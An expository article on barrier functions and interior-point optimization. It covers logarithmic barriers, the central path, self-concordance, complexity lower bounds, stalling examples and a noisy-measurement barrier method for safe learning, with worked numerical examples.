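# Barrier functions and interior-point methods for keeping an optimizer inside its constraints

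## Three ways to handle a constraint: penalty, rejection and barrier

A barrier function is an extra term in an optimization objective. It grows without limit as a candidate solution approaches the boundary of the region the constraints allow. An algorithm that minimizes the combined function stays inside that region because the function rises to infinity at the boundary, and its slope pushes the algorithm back as it gets close. Interior-point methods are algorithms based on this idea. Margaret Wright (2005), in *The interior-point revolution in optimization*, calls them "a pervasive feature of the optimization landscape", and researchers have since applied barriers to reinforcement learning and robot control.

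Penalties and rejection are simpler alternatives to barriers. A penalty adds a finite amount to the objective when a candidate breaks a constraint, and rejection discards any candidate that breaks one. The three methods differ mainly in the slope they give the optimizer near the limit, which a problem with one variable is enough to show.

### Objective, constraint, slack and multiplier

An optimization problem has an objective, a function f(x) that the optimizer tries to make as small as possible by choosing x, a list of numbers. (To maximize a function, minimize its negative.) A constraint is a condition that x must meet. With m constraints the problem reads:

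minimize f(x) subject to sᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, m

The slack of constraint i, written sᵢ(x), is the amount by which x satisfies it. If a lorry's limit is ten tonnes, a load of seven tonnes gives a slack of three and a load of eleven gives a slack of minus one. A point is feasible if no slack is negative, and strictly feasible if every slack is positive. The feasible set consists of all feasible points. A constraint is active if its slack is zero at the best feasible point.

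Each constraint also has a multiplier, λᵢ, which measures how much the objective would gain per unit of relaxation. It is the pressure against that constraint. Forsgren, Gill and Wright (2002), in *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization*, define multipliers by a balance of slopes at the solution:

∇f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ ∇sᵢ(x), with λᵢ ≥ 0 and λᵢ·sᵢ(x) = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient, the list of a function's slopes along each coordinate. The first equation means that, to first order, any step that improves the objective would violate a constraint that has no slack left. The last equation makes the multiplier zero wherever slack remains, because relaxing a constraint that does not bind gains nothing. In well-behaved problems, this definition of the multiplier agrees with the one that defines it as the rate at which the best objective value improves as the constraint is relaxed.

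An active constraint can also have a multiplier of zero. Forsgren and colleagues give the example of minimizing ½(x₁² + x₂²) subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 and x₂ ≥ 2. At the solution, (2, 2), both slacks are zero, but the multipliers are 2 and 0. The second multiplier is zero because the first constraint alone would give the same solution.

The toy problem is to maximize c·x subject to x ≤ 1, with c = 1. The slack is 1 − x, and the constraint is active at the best feasible point, x = 1. Moving the limit to 1.01 would raise the best objective value by 0.01, so the multiplier is 1, the same as c. The objective pulls x to the right with a constant strength of 1, and the methods differ in how they counter that pull.

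### Penalties

A penalty leaves the objective alone at every feasible point and adds a charge outside. Textbooks call it an exterior penalty for that reason. The quadratic version squares the violation:

f(x) + (ρ/2) Σᵢ max(0, −sᵢ(x))²

Past the limit, the toy problem is to minimize −x + (ρ/2)(x − 1)². The slope is zero where ρ(x − 1) = 1, so x = 1 + 1/ρ. With ρ = 10, the optimizer settles at 1.1, which is 0.1 past the limit.

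A better choice of ρ would not fix this. The quadratic penalty has no slope inside the region or at its edge, while the objective has a slope of magnitude 1, so the optimizer crosses the edge and stops only where the violation is large enough for the two slopes to balance. With ρ = 1000 it stops at 1.001. Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* describes the quadratic penalty as not exact, meaning that its minimizer generally differs from the true solution at every positive ρ. The usual approach is to solve a series of problems with ρ rising towards infinity, but this makes the function curve ever more steeply in some directions than in others, so it becomes harder for many algorithms to minimize. Too small a ρ can be worse, because the penalized function may have no minimum. In one of the chapter's examples, minimizing −5x₁² + x₂² with x₁ fixed at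 1, the solution is (1, 0), but the penalized function decreases without limit for any ρ below 10.

The linear penalty charges in proportion to the violation:

f(x) + κ Σᵢ max(0, −sᵢ(x))

The penalty has slope κ everywhere outside the region. If κ = 2, each unit x moves past 1 lowers the objective by 1 but adds 2 to the penalty, so the minimum is at exactly x = 1. If κ = 0.9, the same move lowers the total by 0.1, and x increases without bound. The penalty's slope jumps from 0 to κ at the edge, so it has no single gradient there, which is awkward for algorithms that assume smoothness.

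*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* works through the mirror image of this problem (minimize x subject to x ≥ 1) and finds the same threshold of 1. It also states the general theorem that a solution of the constrained problem is a local minimizer of the penalized one whenever κ exceeds the largest multiplier. This condition is hard to check when choosing κ, because the multipliers are usually unknown until the problem is solved.

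### Rejection

Rejection tests each candidate point and discards any that violates a constraint. This is equivalent to setting the objective to +∞ at those points. In the toy problem, every x up to 1 passes, and 1.0001 is rejected just as 1000 is.

Rejection leaves the objective's slope unchanged inside the region. Outside, the value is infinite everywhere, so there is no slope to indicate the way back. At the edge, the value jumps to infinity. Forsgren and colleagues consider the resulting function "effectively impossible to minimize" as it stands.

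Rejection can still serve as a filter around another search. Suppose the optimizer starts at 0 and moves right in steps of 0.3. It reaches 0.9, tries 1.2 and discards it. If it halves its step after every failure, it next tries 1.05, discards that too, accepts 0.975, and continues toward the limit at 1. This works well enough with one variable. With a thousand variables, a discarded step shows only that the combination failed, not which variable caused the failure or how close the last accepted point was to failing.

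### Barriers

Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook chapter *Interior-point methods* introduces the logarithmic barrier as a smooth stand-in for that jump from zero to infinity. The combined function is:

f(x) − η Σᵢ log sᵢ(x)

The positive number η is the barrier weight (textbooks often write 1/t instead). As a slack shrinks to zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the barrier term, which has a minus sign, goes to plus infinity. The gradient of the barrier term is −η Σᵢ ∇sᵢ(x)/sᵢ(x). When the optimizer follows the combined function downhill, this term pushes it away from each limit with a strength that grows as one over the slack. The chapter gives a mechanical analogy in which the objective pulls on a particle, the walls repel it, and the particle comes to rest where the forces cancel.

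For the toy problem, the function to minimize is −x − η log(1 − x). Its derivative is zero where η/(1 − x) = 1, so the slack, 1 − x, equals η. With η = 0.1 the solution is x = 0.9, which is as far below the limit as the quadratic penalty's solution was above it. Dividing η by the slack, 0.1/0.1, also recovers the multiplier of 1, so the barrier solution provides an estimate of how strongly the objective pushes against the constraint. Reducing η moves the solution towards 1 along a curve called the central path.

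The inverse barrier uses η Σᵢ 1/sᵢ(x) instead, and its push grows as 1/sᵢ(x)². With the same η, the push balances the pull at a slack of √0.1 ≈ 0.32, so x settles near 0.68. The logarithmic barrier is far more common today.

The table gives the strength of the push back towards the feasible region at several points of the toy problem. The opposing pull is 1 at every point.

| Method | x = 0 | x = 0.9 | x = 0.99 | x = 1 | x = 1.1 | x = 2 |
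|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty, ρ = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Linear penalty, κ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | jumps from 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rejection | 0 | 0 | 0 | no slope, only a jump | none | none |
| Logarithmic barrier, η = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | infinite | undefined | undefined |
| Inverse barrier, η = 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1000 | infinite | undefined | undefined |

The undefined entries matter. A negative number has no real logarithm, so the logarithmic barrier has neither a value nor a slope outside the region, and it cannot bring back an optimizer that has got out. (The formula 1/s does give a number for negative slack, but a meaningless one, and the inverse barrier likewise applies only inside.)

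The logarithmic barrier can also cause trouble inside the feasible region, because −log s keeps falling as the slack s grows. Forsgren and colleagues repeat an example due to Powell: minimize −1/(x² + 1) subject to x ≥ 1. The solution is x = 1, but far to the right the objective is almost flat while −log(x − 1) goes on falling, so the combined function has no lowest point. It still has a local minimum near 1, which an optimizer will find if it starts close enough. The inverse barrier does not have this problem, because 1/s stays positive.

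### What a barrier needs

A penalty can start from any point, feasible or not, and rejection needs only a yes-or-no test of feasibility. A barrier needs a strictly feasible starting point. In the toy problem, it cannot start at x = 1, which is the best answer but is not strictly feasible. Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, observes that for the early barrier methods, finding a feasible start was often as difficult as solving the optimization problem. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, describe standard procedures for this preliminary search, known as phase I. For convex problems (roughly, those with a bowl-shaped objective and a feasible set without dents or holes), these procedures do not change the order of the total work. Some problems have no strictly feasible point. For example, the requirement that x equal 1, written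 as the pair x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1, has only one feasible point, and it lies on the boundary of both constraints. Barrier methods usually handle such equalities separately.

A barrier also needs a numerical slack so that it can take the logarithm, whereas rejection needs only a pass or a fail. The slack depends on how the constraint is written. The condition (1 − x)³ ≥ 0 permits exactly the same points as 1 − x ≥ 0, but its logarithm is three times as large, and with η = 0.1 the optimizer now settles at 0.7. A change of units makes no difference, since multiplying the slack by 100 only adds a constant to the logarithm. Forsgren and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the constraint x² ≥ 0 excludes nothing but its logarithmic barrier is infinite at x = 0.

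### A short history

The economist Ragnar Frisch proposed a "logarithmic potential method" in 1955, though Forsgren and colleagues point out that he used the gradient of a logarithmic function to stay feasible and did not minimize the function itself. Carroll published the inverse barrier in 1961. Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick developed the full theory in a 1968 book, with convergence proofs and software, and Shanno credits them with inventing interior-point methods. In 1967 the Soviet mathematician I. I. Dikin had published an interior method for linear programming (where the objective and constraints are all linear), which Western researchers rediscovered in the 1980s. By then barrier methods had fallen out of use, partly because of fears of numerical trouble near the boundary that later proved mostly unfounded. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar announced an interior method for linear programming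 whose running time provably grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, and he soon claimed that it ran 50 or 100 times faster than the best existing codes. The early speed claims did not hold up, according to Stephen Wright's *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025), but they set off a decade of work that produced fast solvers. In 1985 researchers showed that Karmarkar's method was a form of the old logarithmic barrier. Between 1988 and 1994, Yurii Nesterov and Arkadi Nemirovskii explained why the logarithm works so well. Its curvature limits how fast that curvature can change, a property they named self-concordance. Any barrier that has this property and can be computed quickly enough yields an efficient algorithm for its convex problem. Nesterov received the Gauss Prize, the International Mathematical Union's award for applied work, in July 2026.

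### Distance from the limit, and errors in the slack

In the toy problem, the gap of 0.1 between the barrier solution and the limit equals η. It is not a dependable safety margin, because anyone who wants a better objective value has a reason to make η smaller. Does a barrier method keep away from the limit, then, or only approach it from the permitted side?

The other difficulty is that the slack, 1 − x, can be wrong. Suppose the true limit is 0.8 and somebody has entered 1 by mistake. The barrier works as designed, and x settles at 0.9 with a measured slack of 0.1. The true slack is −0.1, so the barrier has failed to keep x within the true limit.

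## Running the logarithmic barrier method

The logarithmic barrier method solves a series of barrier problems with smaller and smaller η, starting each one from the previous answer. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, give the procedure in essentially these steps:

1. Find a strictly feasible point (phase I), and choose a starting η and a tolerance ε.
2. Minimize f(x) − η Σᵢ log sᵢ(x) by Newton's method, starting from the current point.
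3. Stop if m·η is below ε, where m is the number of constraints.
4. Otherwise divide η by a fixed factor k > 1 and go back to step 2.

Skipping the loop and starting with a tiny η makes the computation numerically unstable, and Newton's method then takes many steps before it starts to converge quickly (Srivastava, Trieu and Ravishankar, 2019, *Lecture 15*).

### Finding a strictly feasible point

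Phase I is itself an optimization problem, with one extra variable u:

minimize u subject to sᵢ(x) + u ≥ 0 for every i

The variable u is the amount by which x may violate each constraint. Any x and a u larger than the worst violation at x together form a strictly feasible starting point for this problem, so the barrier method can solve it. The search can stop as soon as u drops below zero, because every slack is then positive. In a convex problem, a minimum above zero proves that no feasible point exists. If the minimum is exactly zero, there may be feasible points, but none is strictly feasible.

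A variant gives each constraint its own allowance and minimizes the sum of the allowances, which is more useful when the constraints conflict. Boyd and colleagues try both versions on an infeasible set of 100 linear inequalities in 50 variables. The single-allowance version ends at a point that satisfies 39 of the inequalities, and the separate-allowance version ends at one that satisfies 79. In another test, they gradually shift a set of inequalities from feasible to infeasible. The number of Newton steps rises near the crossover, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of one over the distance from it.

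Some interior-point methods don't need phase I. *ArcLP* (2026), a Matlab package for linear programs, starts from infeasible points and still has the best proven bound on the number of steps for methods of this type.

### The central path

For each η, the point x(η) on the central path minimizes the combined function. When η is very large, the objective has little effect, and in a bounded region x(η) lies near the analytic center, the point that minimizes the barrier alone. As η falls, x(η) moves from there towards a solution.

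At x(η) the gradient of the combined function is zero, which means that

∇f(x) = Σᵢ (η/sᵢ(x)) ∇sᵢ(x)

This is the balance of slopes that defined the multipliers in the previous section, with η/sᵢ in the place of λᵢ. So let λᵢ = η/sᵢ(x). All the conditions for a constrained solution then hold except one: the product λᵢ·sᵢ equals η where it should equal zero. Rearranged, the same equation gives the slack of every constraint on the central path:

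sᵢ = η/λᵢ

The barrier leaves less slack at a constraint when the objective pushes harder against it. The λᵢ in this formula depends on the current η, and in well-behaved problems it approaches the true multiplier as η falls.

The other result concerns the objective value, and it needs convexity. With the λᵢ held fixed, consider the function

L(z) = f(z) − Σᵢ λᵢ sᵢ(z)

In a convex problem L is convex. Its gradient is zero at x(η), so x(η) minimizes it over all z, feasible or not. Now let x* be the best feasible point. Its slacks are non-negative, so f(x*) ≥ L(x*), and L(x*) ≥ L(x(η)). Each product λᵢsᵢ at x(η) equals η, so L(x(η)) = f(x(η)) − m·η. Putting these together:

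f(x(η)) − f(x*) ≤ m·η

The algorithm can therefore bound the gap between its current value and the best value even though the best value is unknown, and step 3 of the procedure uses this bound as its stopping rule. With 100 constraints and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, η has to reach 10⁻⁸. For linear programs, Zong, Lee and Yue (2022) also prove a lower bound in *Short-step Methods Are Not Strongly Polynomial-Time*, showing that the gap is at least η/2 once η is small enough.

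### A linear program with two variables

Suppose someone has one hour to divide between two jobs, which pay 1 and 2 per hour. The problem is to maximize x + 2y subject to x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1. The best plan is obviously x = 0, y = 1, with a value of 2. The barrier method minimizes

−x − 2y − η [log x + log y + log(1 − x − y)]

Write λ for η/(1 − x − y), the multiplier estimate for the time limit. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives η/x = λ − 1 and η/y = λ − 2. Since x, y and the unused time add up to one hour,

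η/λ + η/(λ − 1) + η/(λ − 2) = 1

This equation has one root above 2 for each η, and everything else follows from it.

| η | x | y | unused time | λ | value | shortfall from 2 | guarantee, 3η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.311 | 0.452 | 0.237 | 4.214 | 1.214 | 0.786 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.863 | 0.047 | 2.116 | 1.816 | 0.184 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9851 | 0.0050 | 2.010 | 1.980 | 0.020 | 0.03 |

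At η = 1, the solution is still close to the analytic center, (⅓, ⅓). By η = 0.01, the estimate λ is close to 2, the true value of an extra hour. In that row, the unused time is about half of x because the multiplier on the time limit is about twice the multiplier on x ≥ 0. The shortfall is close to 2η rather than 3η because only two of the three constraints are active at the solution.

When an active constraint has a multiplier of zero, its slack shrinks only as the square root of η, because its multiplier estimate is also falling to zero. In the previous section's example, minimizing ½(x₁² + x₂²) subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 and x₂ ≥ 2, the second constraint is of this kind, and its slack at η = 0.01 is about 0.072. The first constraint's slack is about 0.005, matching the formula with λ = 2.

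### Newton steps

Newton's method fits a quadratic to the function at the current point, with the same slope and curvature, and moves to the quadratic's minimum. The one-variable toy problem (maximize x subject to x ≤ 1) shows what this does near a barrier. In terms of the slack s = 1 − x, the function to minimize is s − η log s, up to a constant. Its slope is 1 − η/s and its curvature is η/s², so a Newton step gives

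s_new = s·(2 − s/η)

Each step squares the relative error, 1 − s/η. An error of 25% becomes 6.25% and then 0.39%. But if s is more than 2η, the step makes the slack negative and leaves the feasible region.

Suppose the algorithm is at s = 0.1, the solution for η = 0.1. If it cuts η to 0.08, one Newton step takes it to 0.075, which is close enough to cut η again. If it cuts η to 0.01, the same formula gives a slack of −0.8. The usual remedy is a line search, which keeps halving the step until the slack is positive and the function has gone down. (This relies on exact slack values, which noisy measurements do not provide.) In this example, two shortened steps bring the slack to 0.0068, and three full steps then bring it within about 0.01% of the target. The total is five steps, whereas cutting η by a factor of 1.25 each time, with one Newton step per cut, would take eleven.

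Modern solvers mostly use primal–dual methods, which treat the multipliers as separate unknowns. For the toy problem, the two equations are λ = 1 and λs = η. From s = 0.1 and λ = 1, one Newton step gives s = 0.01 exactly. Few problems are this easy, but Boyd and colleagues describe primal–dual methods as more efficient than the plain barrier method when the user needs high accuracy. Farina (2025), in *Central path and interior-point methods*, notes that commercial solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi use a predictor-corrector method, which is related to the plain one but more advanced.

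### Self-concordance

Newton's method works well where the curvature changes slowly, and near a barrier it changes fast. The standard analysis assumes a fixed limit on the rate of change, and no such limit holds for a function that rises to infinity. Nesterov and Nemirovskii replaced it with a limit relative to the curvature itself. A convex function φ is self-concordant if, along every straight line,

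|φ‴| ≤ 2(φ″)^(3/2)

For −log s the second derivative is 1/s² and the third is −2/s³, so the two sides are equal.

The curvature defines a local unit of length, 1/√φ″. For −log s, that unit is the slack s, so a step shorter than one unit cannot reach the boundary, however close the boundary is. A step of half a unit changes the curvature by at most a factor of four. The quadratic that Newton's method fits is therefore reasonably accurate over a distance proportional to the slack, and the same constants apply to every problem.

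The squared slope of a self-concordant barrier must also be at most ν times its curvature, for some fixed number ν. For −log s, the ratio of squared slope to curvature is 1, and a sum of these terms over m constraints satisfies the condition with ν = m. The inverse barrier 1/s fails because its ratio is 1/(2s), which grows without limit as s goes to zero.

These facts lead to a bound on the number of Newton steps. Divide the combined function by η, which does not move its minimum. Far from the minimum, each suitably shortened Newton step lowers the function by at least a fixed constant. Near the minimum the error shrinks quadratically, and a few more steps finish the job. All that remains is to bound how far the old solution lies above the new minimum after η shrinks by a factor of k. Boyd and colleagues show that this excess is at most

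m(k − 1 − log k)

With m = 100 and k = 1.1, this comes to 0.47, so a few steps are enough. With k = 10, it comes to 670, and dividing by the guaranteed decrease per step, which is well below one, makes the bound even larger.

### Short and long reductions

Small cuts therefore give a better bound. With k = 1 + 1/√m, the excess stays near ½ for any m, and the total number of Newton steps grows only as √m times the logarithm of the required accuracy.

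Farina gives a version with a single Newton step per cut, in which k = 1 + 1/(8√m). The proof measures distance from the central path by the length of the Newton step in the local units. This length starts at 1/9 or less, and changing η raises it to at most 1/4. One Newton step turns a length r into at most (r/(1 − r))², which is 1/9 when r = 1/4, so the cycle can repeat forever. The safe factor k depends on the linear program only through m, the number of constraints. The same method can reach the central path from a strictly feasible point far from it, because that point lies on the central path of some other, made-up objective. The algorithm follows that path backwards to the analytic center, then switches to the path of the real objective.

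The algorithm with this guarantee is slow. For 100 constraints, k is 1.0125, and shrinking η by a factor of 10⁸ takes 1,483 steps. Boyd and colleagues recommend k between 10 and 20. On a linear program with 100 inequalities and 50 variables, they reduce the gap from 100 to 10⁻⁶ in a few dozen Newton steps, and the total hardly changes for k above 10. They also solve 100 random linear programs of each size, with between 10 and 1,000 equality constraints and twice as many variables. The number of steps grows very slowly with size, staying between about 15 and 35. The worst-case analysis is therefore a poor guide to choosing k, though it does explain why the number of steps depends so little on the data.

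### The same constraint, written differently

Multiplying a slack by a constant does not change the central path, as the previous section noted, but listing a constraint twice does. The barrier then contains −2η log s, and the slack becomes 2η/λ. In the toy problem with η = 0.1, the solution moves from 0.9 to 0.8, although the duplicate excludes no additional points.

In the problem of the two jobs, listing the time limit twice moves the solution at η = 0.1 from (0.090, 0.863) to (0.089, 0.817). The unused time roughly doubles, from 0.047 to 0.094, and the value falls from 1.816 to 1.723. The guarantee also loosens from 3η to 4η, since there are now four constraints. A redundant constraint such as x + y ≤ 1.01 would also push the solution back, though less. All these versions still lead to the same answer as η goes to zero, and only the path changes. But if a user stops early and treats the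 leftover slack as a margin, the size of that margin depends partly on how the constraints were written. Users can also make use of this effect by giving each constraint its own weight ηᵢ, which produces a slack of ηᵢ/λᵢ and lets them leave more room at one limit than at another.

Such changes have a limited effect. Zong and colleagues compare the central paths of any two self-concordant barriers on the same linear program, at points with equal objective value. They show that each slack differs between the two paths by at most a factor of (1 + √ν)², where ν is the larger of the two barriers' constants. This bound is loose (121 for ν = 100), but it does not depend on the data.

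### Rounding errors near the boundary

In a variant of the toy problem, we minimize −x + ½y² subject to x ≤ 1. On the central path the slack is η, so the curvature is η/s² = 1/η in the x direction and 1 in the y direction. At η = 10⁻⁸ the ratio of the two curvatures is a hundred million, which makes the problem ill-conditioned. By the usual rule of thumb, a computer working with 16 digits would lose eight of them when solving for the Newton step.

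Forsgren and colleagues explain why the rule of thumb is too pessimistic here. The large curvatures all belong to directions that lead towards or away from active constraints. The rounding error ends up mostly in the other directions, along the boundary, where the function curves gently and the next Newton step can correct it. At a corner where as many constraints are active as there are variables, the function curves steeply in every direction, so the ratio need not grow. In the two-job problem, it is only about 18 at η = 0.01.

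Subtraction can do more harm. If x is stored to 16 digits and equals 0.99999999, then the slack 1 − x has only about eight correct digits. Many solvers avoid this by storing the slack as a separate variable, tied to x by an equation.

### Central paths with many bends

An interior method moves in straight steps near a curved path, called the central path, so it needs many steps when the path has many sharp bends. Researchers have built linear programs with such paths, modeled on the Klee–Minty cube. This is a slightly deformed n-dimensional cube on which the simplex method, the classical algorithm that walks from corner to corner, can visit all 2ⁿ corners before it finds the best one. Deza, Nematollahi and Terlaky added redundant constraints around such a cube, which leave the feasible region unchanged but shift the central path. With enough of them, the path passes close to every corner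 in turn. Their construction needs exponentially many constraints, though, so a large number of steps is less surprising.

Allamigeon, Benchimol and colleagues (2017), in *Log-barrier interior point methods are not strongly polynomial*, removed that weakness. Their linear programs have 2r variables and only 3r + 1 constraints, yet the number of steps grows as 2ʳ. The paper also mentions a nonlinear convex problem with two variables whose central path zigzags forever.

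*No self-concordant barrier interior point method is strongly polynomial* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and Vandame, 2022) shows that replacing the logarithm with another self-concordant barrier cannot always avoid the bends. It gives a linear program with n variables and 2n constraints on which every such barrier needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps. The coefficients are powers of a very large number t. On a logarithmic scale with base t, the central path approaches a chain of straight segments as t grows. The chain is the same for every barrier, and the number of segments is a lower limit on the number of steps. For one variable the chain is a single segment, and for n variables it consists of two copies of the chain for n − 1 variables joined by one more segment, so it has 2ⁿ − 1 segments, which is more than a billion when n is 30.

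This does not contradict the earlier guarantee, because that guarantee depends on the logarithm of the required accuracy, which is extreme here. Some coefficients in the 30-variable example have more than 800 million binary digits, so nobody will meet such a problem in practice.

The results bear on whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning one whose number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the data contain. Stephen Smale listed this question ninth among his major open problems. The known bounds for interior methods also grow with the number of digits, which Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls weakly polynomial time. Interior methods had solved special cases, such as programs with at most two non-zero coefficients in each row, or in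 each column (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2023, *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs*). Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for the general problem on 24 November 2026. The lower bounds still hold, so the new algorithm cannot simply follow the central path of a self-concordant barrier.

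### The Wächter–Biegler example

An interior method is at worst slow on a convex problem, but on a nonconvex one it can stall at a point that is not a solution of any kind. In 2000, Andreas Wächter and Lorenz Biegler published a small example in which the goal is to minimize x subject to x² ≥ 1 and x ≥ ½. The solution is x = 1.

These methods store the slacks as separate variables, s₁ and s₂, and keep both positive. The equations s₁ = x² − 1 and s₂ = x − ½ need not hold at the start. At each iteration, the algorithm computes a step that satisfies linear approximations of these equations, then shortens the step if it would make a slack negative.

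Suppose the algorithm starts at x = −2 with s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1. The first equation holds, but the second does not, since the true slack is −2.5. A full step that changes x by d would set s₁ to 3 − 4d and s₂ to d − 2.5. No full step is possible, because s₁ stays positive only if d < 0.75 and s₂ only if d > 2.5. The best compromise is d = 1.5, where both slack variables reach zero halfway through the step, so the algorithm must stop before x reaches −1.25.

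Later iterations never bring x above −1. Because x² curves upward, its linear approximation always underestimates it, so s₁ never rises above the true value, x² − 1. Since s₁ is positive, x² must stay above 1. A step cannot carry x across the gap between −1 and 1 either, because s₁ would reach zero before x had moved even half the distance to zero. The second constraint therefore remains violated by more than 1.5. An iteration that takes a given fraction of the full step removes the same fraction of the error in the second equation. Since that error can never fall below 1.5, these fractions must shrink towards zero, and the algorithm stalls.

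The argument doesn't depend on the objective, so it applies to every method that chooses its steps this way, however it handles η. At the stalling point, moving x to the right would still reduce the larger violation. Phase I from x = −2 would also fail, but it would stop near x = −0.37, where the worst violation is about 0.87 and any small move increases it.

Wächter and Biegler's own solver, IPOPT, switches to a restoration phase when its steps become too short. This phase sets the objective aside and tries to reduce the constraint violation. A better starting point also solves the problem. From the strictly feasible point x = 2, the plain barrier method computes both slacks directly from x, keeps them positive, and converges to x = 1 as η falls to zero.

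## Keeping every step feasible when constraints are measured with noise

When the line search in the previous section tries a step that is too long, the failed attempt wastes only a little computing time. Suppose instead that an engineer must tune a machine without overheating it, and has no formula for its temperature. The engineer can measure the slack at new settings only by running the machine with them, so a failed attempt overheats it. The thermometer is also noisy, so the engineer never learns the slack exactly.

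Researchers call this problem safe learning. The algorithm chooses points and gets only noisy measurements of the objective and the slacks there. The probability that all of these points are feasible, including the early ones, must be high. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose LB-SGD, a barrier algorithm for this problem. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill using a noisy estimate of the gradient.

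### What the algorithm needs to know

LB-SGD needs a starting point where every slack is at least some known β > 0. Phase I cannot supply one, because its search passes through infeasible points. Methods without a barrier have the same need. For example, the method in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) starts from a policy known to be strictly safe.

The user must also supply upper bounds on the noise and on the curvature Mᵢ of each function. The curvature bound is needed because a constraint that could bend arbitrarily fast might be violated right next to a point with plenty of slack. The proofs assume that the feasible set has a finite diameter R and that no function's slope exceeds some constant L.

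The remaining assumption is that wherever some slacks are small, there is one direction that increases all of them, each at a rate of at least l. In a convex problem, the direction back to the starting point satisfies this. In a sharp cusp between two walls there may be no such direction, because moving away from one wall means moving towards the other. The assumption can fail even with only one constraint, although Usmanova and colleagues treat it as automatic in that case. For example, if we write x ≤ 1 as (1 − x)³ ≥ 0, the slope of the slack falls to zero at the boundary.

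### One step of LB-SGD

From the current point x, the algorithm does the following:

1. Measure the objective, the slacks and their gradients n times, and average the results.
2. Estimate the gradient of the barrier function as g = ∇f − η Σᵢ ∇sᵢ/sᵢ, using the averages.
3. For each constraint, subtract an error margin of (σ/√n)·√ln(1/δ) from the measured slack, where σ is the scale of the noise. The result, aᵢ, is a cautious slack, which the true slack exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. In the same way, compute a cautious upper bound θᵢ on how steeply the slack changes along g.
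4. Move against g by a distance of at most aᵢ/(2θᵢ + √(aᵢMᵢ)), taking the smallest of these values over all constraints. Move less if the barrier function curves too sharply for a step of that length.

The formula in step 4 follows from the curvature bound. Over a distance d, a slack can fall by at most θd + Md²/2, and the formula keeps this below half of a. With a = 0.1, θ = 1 and M = 1, the longest permitted move is 0.043. The slack then falls by at most 0.044, which leaves at least 0.056. Because each step removes less than half of the slack, the slack stays positive however many steps the algorithm takes.

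Usmanova and colleagues point out that nobody can construct a self-concordant barrier for an unknown constraint. The halving rule partly compensates by keeping the factor 1/s² in the barrier's curvature from growing more than fourfold in one step.

For the whole run to be safe, the bounds must hold at every step. With m constraints and T steps, it is enough to divide the permitted probability of failure by mT. For one constraint, 1,000 steps and a 1% overall risk, δ is 10⁻⁵ and the error margin is 3.4σ/√n. A single step at 1% risk would need a margin of 2.1σ/√n, so protecting all 1,000 steps widens the margin by only about 60%.

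This argument does not depend on the accuracy of g. The step length alone keeps the iterates feasible, whatever the direction of movement. The barrier is needed to stop the slack from dwindling, because the permitted step shrinks with the slack and the algorithm would eventually stall. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), a survey, likewise attributes the guarantee to the barrier together with the safe start, the noise assumptions, and the rules for step size and sampling.

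The guarantee also depends on M being a valid upper bound on the curvature. Suppose the cautious slack is 0.1, the slack is flat along the direction of movement (θ = 0), and the user has set M = 1. The rule permits a move of 0.32, which should reduce the slack by at most 0.05. If the true curvature is 4, the same move can reduce the slack by 0.2 and violate the constraint. Overestimating M is safe, but it makes every step shorter.

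### Dividing by a noisy slack

The barrier pushes with strength η/s, which the algorithm must compute from a noisy measurement of the slack s. Suppose the true slack is 0.1 and each measurement is 0.05 too high or too low with equal probability. The computed value of 1/s is then either 6.7 or 20, which averages 13.3, while the true value is 10. The gradient estimate is therefore biased even though the slack measurements are right on average, because the computed push is on average a third too strong.

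The estimate of 1/s, where s is the measured slack, can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that rare measurements produce enormous values. If the true slack is 0.1, errors of ±0.05 give values of 6.7 and 20, while errors of ±0.09 give 5.3 and 100. If the noise is normally distributed, the measured slack can be arbitrarily close to zero. It can even be negative, which makes the barrier push towards the boundary instead of away from it. In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues handle this by replacing any measured slack below a small threshold with the threshold itself.

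A small error e in the measured slack s changes the barrier's push, η/s, by about ηe/s². To keep the error in the push constant, the noise must shrink in proportion to s². Averaging n measurements reduces noise only by a factor of √n, so n must grow as 1/s⁴, and halving the slack requires about sixteen times as many measurements.

The convergence proof for nonconvex problems requires a gradient error of at most η/4. In the toy problem from the first section (maximize x subject to x ≤ 1) with η = 0.1, that limit is 0.025. If a single slack measurement has noise of 0.1, meeting the limit takes roughly 1,600 measurements at a slack of 0.1, 25,600 at 0.05, and 410,000 at 0.025.

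### How far the iterates stay from the boundary

With costs like these, it matters how small the slack can get during a run. Given enough measurements per step, Usmanova and colleagues prove that with high probability no cautious slack ever falls below c·η, where

c = ½ · (l / (4L(2m + 1)))ᵐ

The proof shows that when the smallest slack drops below η·l/(L(2m + 1)), the terms from the nearby constraints outweigh the rest of the gradient estimate, and the next step cannot reduce the product of the small slacks. With one constraint, the slack itself stops falling. With several, one slack may keep shrinking while the others grow, so the bound must hold for the worst possible split, which is why m appears as an exponent.

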